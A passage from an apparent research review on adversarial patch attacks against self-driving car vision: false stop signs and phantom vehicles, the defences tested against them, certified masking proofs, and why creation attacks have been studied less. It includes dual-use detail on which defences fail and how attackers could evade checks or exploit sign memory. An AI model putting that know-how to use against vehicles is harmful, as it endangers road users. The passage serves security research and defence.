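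The best method can also depend on whether the defender has seen the patch before. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from two neural networks, the older VGG16 and a vision transformer. The VGG16 features gave almost perfect results on patches from the training set, but the transformer features generalised better to new patches. An attacker can always make a new patch, so the test on new patches is closer to what a defender would face.

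### How DiffSign fared

Ma and colleagues tested three patch-finding defences on DiffSign's prints, which look like graffiti or cartoons. The defences were NAPGuard; SAC, which outlines and masks suspicious areas; and NutNet, which uses a generative model to find content unlike ordinary images. Lin, Zhao and colleagues introduced NutNet in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024). Unlike Feng's team, they included creation attacks among the threats they considered.

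| Defence | Attack success with the defence | Real signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | – |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

Without a defence, DiffSign's false stop sign succeeded in 82.2% of simulated scenes, so NAPGuard apparently made no difference. NutNet almost halved the success rate, but it also removed nearly every real sign. False signs were eleven times as likely as real ones to get past it, so a sign detected by a car using NutNet would be more likely to be false than one detected without it.

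Ma's team attributed these results to the similarity between their prints and real signs. Real signs are also bright shapes with sharp edges, printed to attract attention, so a defence that looks for unusual texture has to remove both or keep both.

Ma and colleagues also tried ContraNet, which checks whether what an image appears to show matches the features behind the model's label. It caught the prints without text but missed those with text, even text that people might not be able to read. They therefore suggested training sign detectors to rely more on wording. An attacker would then have to make the word "STOP" more legible, so more people would recognise the print as a stop sign.

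Simple filters, such as JPEG compression, median blur and added noise, also stopped only some DiffSign attacks. Most reduced the attack's success when applied strongly, but the team judged them impractical for cars. Noise can even help an attacker. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests, digital patches made the classifier ResNet-18 give the attacker's label 46% of the time on clean images and about 78% on noisy ones. The noise probably obscured the real objects more than it obscured the patch.

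### How AdvRoad fared

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against posters that make a 3D detector report a vehicle on an empty road. In one, they added the posters to the detector's training images and trained it for two more passes. The conspicuous AdvPoster design then succeeded less than 2% of the time, but the road-coloured AdvRoad posters still succeeded about 20%.

The other defence was a small network that finds posters in the image and masks them before the detector runs. On the ResNet50 version of BEVDet, it cut AdvPoster's success rate from 91.0% to 19.7%, and AdvRoad's from 62.6% to 32.4%. AdvPoster succeeded more often against the undefended detector, but AdvRoad succeeded more often once either defence was in place. Disguising the print to fool drivers can therefore also help it get past software, since both have to distinguish it from the road.

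AdvPoster's result of under 2% does not show that the retrained detector would resist every conspicuous poster. Each training run produces a single AdvPoster, so the detector was tested on the same design it was retrained on. An attacker could optimise another poster against the retrained detector. *PHANTOM* (2025), which uses distorted pictures that look like solid objects from the right angle, argues more broadly that adversarial training cannot cover every geometric variation of such pictures.

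### Does the object belong there?

A checker can also test whether the reported object makes sense in its setting, without judging whether the pattern is adversarial. Nassi and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, built such a checker after fooling driver assistance systems with projected images. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph braked to 14 mph. In another test, they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a roadside television for half a second, and the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road.

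These were ordinary pictures of people and signs, so they differ from the abstract stickers of 2018. A person who had time to look would recognise the object but would also see that it was only a picture. Their checker, GhostBusters, tries to make the same distinction for road signs with four small neural networks:

- The context network sees the area around the sign, with the sign itself removed, and judges whether a sign would normally be there.
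- The surface network sees the sign in colour and looks for unrealistic textures, such as bricks or leaves showing through a projection.
- The light network sees only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign gives off more light than a real one.
- The depth network sees how points in the image have moved between frames, which gives clues to how far away they are.

A fifth network combines the internal features of the four and decides whether the sign is real. The team collected real signs by driving around a city at night, and false ones by driving past projections on nine surfaces. At a setting that rejected no real signs in the test, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the projections, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. GhostBusters took 1.2 milliseconds per sign. It reduced the rate at which projections fooled seven sign detectors from between 81.2%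 and 99.7% to less than 1% on average.

The checker rejected no real signs in a test of 5,108 images, but it could still wrongly reject about one in 1,700. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in other cities, in daylight or on new surfaces. Nassi and colleagues did test eight methods that an informed attacker might use to fool the checker itself. The combined system was, on average, over 50% more accurate than any of its networks alone. An attacker has to fool several networks at once, and changing a projection's colours gives little control over its apparent depth.

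A printed poster would probably be harder for GhostBusters to detect than a projection. It reflects daylight as a real sign does, so the light network would have little to detect. Bricks don't show through a poster as they do through a projection, although the surface network might still flag an abstract pattern. The depth network could detect that a sticker is part of a wall, but a poster on a pole is as flat and as far from the background as a real sign.

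An attacker can pass the remaining check, the context network, by putting the poster where a sign might be, as several of the road tests did. The check still limits where a print can go, since it should flag a stop sign on a pedestrian's shirt or an office wall as suspicious. But a strict rule would also reject some real signs, such as those that road workers hold or that fold out from school buses.

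### What other frames and sensors can add

Tracking already filters out many false objects that last only a frame or two. Wang and colleagues therefore optimised AdvRoad's posters to work from many positions and distances. However, they measured success rates on separate images, so their results do not show how often a false vehicle would persist across frames.

Requiring an object to stay in view for a minimum time works better against projected images than against printed ones. The Tesla in Nassi's tests recognised every projected stop sign that lasted longer than 0.42 seconds. A car that waited one second would ignore a stop sign shown for half a second in an advertisement. But a printed poster stays in view for the whole approach, which takes just over two seconds from 30 metres away at 30 mph. Waiting longer would also leave less room to brake for a real sign.

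Lidar or a stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views, could expose a false vehicle more directly because an AdvRoad poster has no height. To defeat a working lidar check, the attacker would have to put something solid on the road or attack the lidar as well.

Depth is much less help with signs, because real signs are flat too. It could expose a sticker on a wall, since most traffic signs stand clear of the surface behind them, but it could not expose a poster on a pole. Lidar may also be too coarse to measure a sign's outline. At 20 metres, a stop sign 75 cm across fills about 2 degrees of the view, so a lidar with 16 beams spread over 30 degrees would hit it with only one or two of them. The strength of the reflection might be more useful, because traffic signs usually have a coating that sends light back towards its source, and ordinary paper does not. However, an attacker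 could print on reflective material.

A car with a second sensor may not use it to overrule the camera. The Tesla that braked for the projected pedestrian had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a solid body there. Nassi and colleagues concluded that such systems act on the camera's detection even when other sensors don't confirm it, to avoid potentially fatal mistakes. A car that braked only for pedestrians its radar also detected might eventually hit someone the radar had missed.

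### What a certified defence proves

Only test results support the defences described so far, and a new attack may get past them. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that no patch up to a given size can change the result, whatever its colours or position in the image.

One method for image classifiers covers parts of the image with blank masks. The defender chooses a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. The defender then takes a clean image x and covers it with every possible pair of masks, M₁ and M₂. The image earns a certificate if the classifier f always gives the correct label y:

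f(x with M₁ and M₂) = y, for every pair of masks

Suppose an attacker adds a patch. One of the masks hides it, leaving the same picture as the clean image under that mask. The label then stays y whichever second mask the system adds, because the defender has already checked every pair of masks on the clean image. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and the classifier gives a wrong label, one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the label back to y. The system can therefore find the correct label by looking for one that no second mask changes.

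For a single-label classifier, a certified defense covers creation attacks. If a photograph of a banana has a certificate, no sticker within the size limit can make the system call it a toaster.

However, this kind of proof starts from an image known to be clean, and a system in use receives images that may not be. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods can never certify an image whose label a patch has changed. They may recover the right label but cannot prove that it is right. MRCert uses more masks. If pairs of masks change the label, it looks for a first mask after which no combination of three more masks changes the label again. If it finds one, it can certify the recovered label, assuming that the image contains at most one patch and that the classifier would have labelled the clean version correctly.

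Zhou's team attacked 500 ImageNet photographs, each 224 pixels square. MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images whose label a 16-pixel patch had changed, while PatchCURE, the leading earlier masking method, certified none. MRCert's rate was 24.8% with 32-pixel patches, which are still small, covering 2% of the image. The method is also slow. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image, while a car's camera may deliver 30 images a second.

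### Why the guarantees for detectors leave out false objects

MRCert applies only to image classifiers. The best-known certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard (2021) and ObjectSeeker (2022), cover only "patch hiding attacks", which cause real objects to be missed. They prove that a patch within certain limits cannot make the system miss particular real objects, but they do not prove that it cannot add a false one.

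A guarantee against false objects would be hard to provide even in principle. Certificates allow the patch to contain any colours, including an exact photograph of a stop sign. A detector guaranteed never to report a stop sign because of a patch of a certain size would also have to ignore real stop signs of that size, because the two images could be identical in every pixel. Masking has the same difficulty, since any mask that hides the whole sticker would also hide a real sign in its place.

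A guarantee is more plausible for objects much larger than the patch, such as a lorry that fills half the image, because any one mask would leave most of a real lorry visible. A guarantee for signs would have to rely on something the patch cannot change, such as a trusted map.

### The cost of a higher detection threshold

The simplest defence is to raise the detection threshold, which makes false objects harder to create but real ones easier to hide. Even without an attack, a detector with a higher threshold may miss a real sign that is distant, dirty or partly covered, or report it only when the car is closer.

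Raising the confidence threshold would be worthwhile if false objects usually had lower scores than real ones. Braunegg and colleagues found that the false objects on their printed patches and the detector's other reports had similar ranges of confidence. If both were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 would remove half of each.

### Why memory makes the defender's job harder

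If a car stores a sign the first time its software accepts it, a checker has to reject a false sign every time the detector reports it during the approach. The table shows the chance that the car stores the false sign at least once, assuming that a poster has a 50% chance of fooling the detector in each segment of the approach, that the checker examines every false report, and that the segments are independent. An approach has about five segments if the car needs roughly half a second to store a sign, and about 45 if one frame is enough.

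| False reports that the checker rejects | False signs accepted in each segment | Stored at least once in 5 segments | Stored at least once in 45 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 5% | 23% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 20% |

A checker that rejects 90% of false reports could therefore fail on most of the car's approaches to a sticker if the car reacts to a single accepted frame. It could fail less often than the table suggests if it tends to make the same decision about similar frames.

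A car that remembers signs also has several chances to accept a real one, so a manufacturer could use a stricter checker, or require several accepted frames before storing a sign, and lose fewer real signs than it would without memory. The car could also delete a stored sign if closer, clearer frames contradict it. But it would have to distinguish a sign that was never there from one hidden by a passing lorry, and a disappearance attack could then make the car delete a real sign it had already stored.

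## Why has creation received less optimisation work than other attacks?

The idea that creation attacks have received less optimisation work comes from a remark about a single experiment. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues wrote that they had spent "considerably less time optimizing these attacks" than their disappearance attacks, and called the results preliminary for that reason. They compared creation only with disappearance, and left misclassification attacks on detectors for future work. They did not discuss other teams' efforts, and had little basis to, because they were presenting the creation attack as new.

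Several later papers sort attacks by goal, but their lists give only a rough idea of effort because they count publications, not time spent. The 2018 paper, for example, would count once for disappearance and once for creation, although the team tested disappearance much more thoroughly.

### Where creation is rare and where it is not

Guesmi and colleagues reviewed 94 physical attacks and tabulated the goals of about half of them. Their tables list misclassification as the goal of all 26 attacks on classifiers. This is weak evidence about creation, because an attack on a single-label classifier can be both misclassification and creation. The 26 include Brown's toaster sticker and the *DARTS* logos.

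Of the survey's 25 attacks on detectors, 23 hide objects, and 19 of those do nothing else. Three add what the survey calls phantom objects, and all three can also hide real ones. DPatch may be a fourth, since the table lists one of its goals as "CA", which the survey does not define. Five attacks change the labels of real objects, so creation and misclassification are both rare compared with disappearance.

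Of the three phantom-object attacks, only Zhao's nested poster relies on print alone. Poltergeist disturbs the camera with sound and needs no print. *TPatch* (2024) describes a printed patch that takes effect only when the attacker distorts the camera image by aiming ultrasound at the car's motion sensors.

Reviews may also undercount creation attacks. The table of goals in Guesmi's survey leaves out the 2018 paper, and the survey's summary of that paper gives the disappearance attack's success rates without mentioning the creation attack. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving vehicles. Its list of attack goals cites Zhao's paper for hiding stop signs, but not for creating them.

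Research on attacking person detectors is the most one-sided. All 12 of these attacks in Guesmi's table hide people, seven from ordinary cameras and five from infrared ones. The survey describes concealment from surveillance cameras as the main goal of this research, and the pattern is usually on something the person wears or holds. That person has an obvious reason to hide from the camera but little reason to make it report a second person.

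Creation attacks are also rare in research on camera-based 3D detectors. In their paper on AdvRoad, Wang and colleagues call false-positive attacks on these detectors "poorly studied". They list five physical studies that hide objects from camera-based detectors and only one that creates objects, the earlier AdvPoster work. For lidar-based detectors, they list five studies that hide objects and four that create them, including one that does both.

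For traffic signs, the gap almost disappears. Wang and colleagues listed six studies that had hidden or created signs in the physical world with stickers or posters. Five hid signs and four created them, including three that did both. Sato's study only created signs. The list has no column for misclassification, so it can't show how much attention creation has received compared with misclassification.

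| Kind of model | Source | Studies or attacks that hide objects | Studies or attacks that create objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors in general | Guesmi and colleagues | 23 of 25 | 3 of 25, or 4 with DPatch |
| Person detectors only | Guesmi and colleagues | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 3D detectors using cameras | Wang and colleagues, on AdvRoad | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 3D detectors using lidar | Wang and colleagues, on AdvRoad | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
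| Traffic sign detectors | Wang and colleagues, on sign recognition | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

### Limited resources

Eykholt and colleagues blamed "resource constraints" for preparing the creation sticker less thoroughly. This is the most direct evidence about any team's choices, because the researchers were explaining their own. But it applies to only one paper, and it doesn't explain why they prioritised disappearance when resources were short, or why research on person detectors and 3D detectors did too. The other explanations are mostly inferences from what researchers wrote about their methods and aims.

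### Methods made for objects that are already there

Researchers attacked classifiers before they attacked detectors, and a classifier attack normally starts with a real object. Eykholt and colleagues noted that classification always assumes an object is present, so the attacker only has to change the class probabilities. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes two new types of attack that emerged with detectors, hiding and appearing, in addition to misclassification. *Overload* (2023) counts at least four goals for attacks on detectors, the fourth being to shift an object's bounding box.

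Disappearance and creation attacks were therefore both new, but disappearance could reuse more of the earlier work. Eykholt's team could adapt RP2 and still put stickers on a real stop sign. For creation, they had no sign to work with and had to design a loss that covered both the bounding box and its label. If time was short, it made sense to finish the disappearance attack first.

Shen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for attackers' choice of methods. Half of the attacks in their review changed the surface appearance of objects. They thought this was probably because such attacks directly adapt the pixel changes used in digital research. Their explanation is about methods, not goals, but a researcher who starts by altering an object's surface will probably also start by asking whether the detector still recognises that object.

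An attacker who fires laser pulses at a lidar sensor can add points to its picture of the surroundings, so creating a false obstacle is a natural attack to try. Creation is nearly as common as hiding in lidar research. The available tools may therefore have influenced which attacks researchers tried, although a list of eight studies is weak evidence.

Inheriting methods from classifier attacks can't fully explain why creation received less work. The toaster sticker, published in 2017, was also a classifier attack, and it worked without a particular object in the scene. Eykholt and colleagues say that their creation attack resembles it, so they had a starting point for creation too. Creation also has a practical advantage that should have attracted researchers. Hiding an object usually requires physical access to it, as Wang and colleagues point out in the AdvRoad paper, but an attacker can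 put a poster on a public road without touching anyone's car.

### Is a missed object worse than a false one?

Some researchers thought that hiding objects mattered more than creating them. Wang and colleagues tested only disappearance attacks on production cars because these "most directly impair" a sign recognition system, whose purpose is to detect signs. However, they were choosing which existing attacks to test, not which new ones to develop.

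Shen and colleagues' classification of attacks suggests a similar view. They list failing to detect a vehicle ahead as a safety hazard, but put false obstacles under "mobility degradation", where the harm is a car stuck on the road and the traffic jam behind it. Only "a few works" had that aim, and none of the four they cite used a printed pattern in front of a camera. Three made lidar report an obstacle, and the other used false GPS signals to make a car detect a permanent red light.

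It is reasonable to believe that a false stop sign is less dangerous than a missed one. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, while a car that sees a false one will usually just stop. This reasoning applies less well to a false vehicle on a fast road. Wang and colleagues argue in the AdvRoad paper that false obstacles pose similar safety risks to missed ones, because a car may brake suddenly or swerve into another lane. They did not measure how often either error leads to a crash, so their argument rests on plausible scenarios.

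The belief also explains research choices in some fields better than in others. It could have influenced research on cars, where both errors can cause accidents, but it has little to do with shirts that hide people from surveillance cameras, because the wearer wants to avoid detection.

### How researchers scored their attacks

In their 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues wrote that a real system would generally act on a majority of predictions, not on a few frames. Their disappearance attacks on YOLO v2 met that standard in every test, while their creation stickers fell short of it in at least one video. A team would naturally prefer to develop and present the attack that met its own standard.

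Later studies mostly reported average success over frames, which also tends to favour hiding. They seldom tested how a complete vehicle would respond. Shen and colleagues found such tests in only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection, and in about a quarter of all the work they reviewed. They then built a simulation platform and ran attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole driving system.

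Few teams were therefore able to notice that a sign needs to fool some cars only briefly. If more teams had known this, they might have taken a creation attack that succeeds in 30% of frames more seriously.

A low score may not discourage work, though, and could attract researchers who want to improve on it, as Zhao and colleagues did in 2019. In driving tests, their creation attack slightly outperformed their own disappearance attack on an ordinary count of frames, so nobody needed a new measure after that to see that creation could work well. The choice of measure probably influenced the 2018 paper more than the work that followed.

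### Why not put up a real sign?

Researchers may also have neglected creation attacks because attackers have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues made a general argument of this kind in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In well over fifty papers, mostly on defences, they found much the same rules for the attacker, who receives an ordinary image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, but found no compelling example.

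Gilmer and colleagues' example of knocking over a stop sign is about reliability as well as effort. A subtly altered sign may not fool the car's model, but the car can't detect a sign that is no longer standing, whatever the light or viewing angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so manufacturers already have to design cars to cope with missing ones. They argue that if an attacker can reach the same goal more easily without causing a labelling error, the game may leave out something important about security.

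They do not apply this argument to creation attacks, where the easier option would be a replica stop sign, but another of their examples supports doing so. They write that an attacker facing both a face recognition camera and a human guard would prefer a disguise that fools both to glasses that fool only the software. A replica sign would likewise fool both the driver and the car. A driver who sees only an abstract sticker has no reason to stop and may override the car's mistake.

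The usual reply is that people would have a replica sign removed but might ignore a sticker for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues' own scheme allows for such an attack in its "non-suspicious input" category, where the attacker can present anything that would look real to a person, without starting from a particular image. They also accept that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and may be easier to deny.

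The closest parallel in their paper is earlier research on recordings that people could not understand but that devices interpreted as spoken commands. Gilmer and colleagues point out that hiding the command only matters if someone is present to hear it and the device doesn't confirm it aloud. Similarly, a sticker is better than a replica sign only if somebody would otherwise remove the replica and the cars' behaviour doesn't lead people to the sticker. A line of cars stopping beside the same blank wall would soon attract attention. The reply therefore gives a reason to study creation attacks, but it rests on an untested assumption about what people would do.

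The real-sign objection is a poor explanation for the gap. It applies at least as strongly to disappearance attacks, because pushing over a sign is easier than making a replica and putting it up. If researchers had avoided attacks with simple physical alternatives, they should have avoided hiding stop signs before they avoided creation attacks. Gilmer and colleagues published their paper in July 2018, which was probably too late to influence the 2018 experiments.

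### Simple attacks may already be good enough

Further optimisation may also help little against cars that remember signs, because a creation attack needs to succeed in only one segment of the approach. The table shows how much an attacker gains by raising the success rate in each segment by ten percentage points, assuming five independent segments with the same rate.

| Improvement in each segment | Disappearance, whole approach | Creation, whole approach |
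|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | from 0.001% to 0.03% | from 41% to 67% |
| From 50% to 60% | from 3% to 8% | from 97% to 99% |
| From 80% to 90% | from 33% to 59% | from 99.97% to 99.999% |

With m segments and a success rate of f in each, a small increase in f raises the overall success of a creation attack by

m · (1 − f)^(m − 1)

times that increase. For a disappearance attack, the multiplier is

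m · f^(m − 1)

An improvement helps both attacks equally when f is 50%, helps creation more below that, and helps disappearance more above it. A creation attack therefore gains most from the first stages of optimisation and very little from the last. A disappearance attack needs those last stages, because even with a 90% success rate in each segment, there is a 41% chance that the car will store the sign in memory.

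This can't explain why researchers neglected creation before 2025, when Wang and colleagues first reported this kind of memory. Their paper describes the design as unexpected. Memory could be a reason not to close the gap now, but only for attackers whose patterns already work fairly often. A pattern made on one model and used on a closed commercial system may start near the top of the table, where a small improvement makes a large difference. A false sign meant to stop a car must also work from far enough away, and the formula for memory does not account for that.

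Some recent work has focused on appearance instead. With AdvRoad, Wang and colleagues gave up some of AdvPoster's high success rate to try to make the posters less noticeable and harder to defend against.
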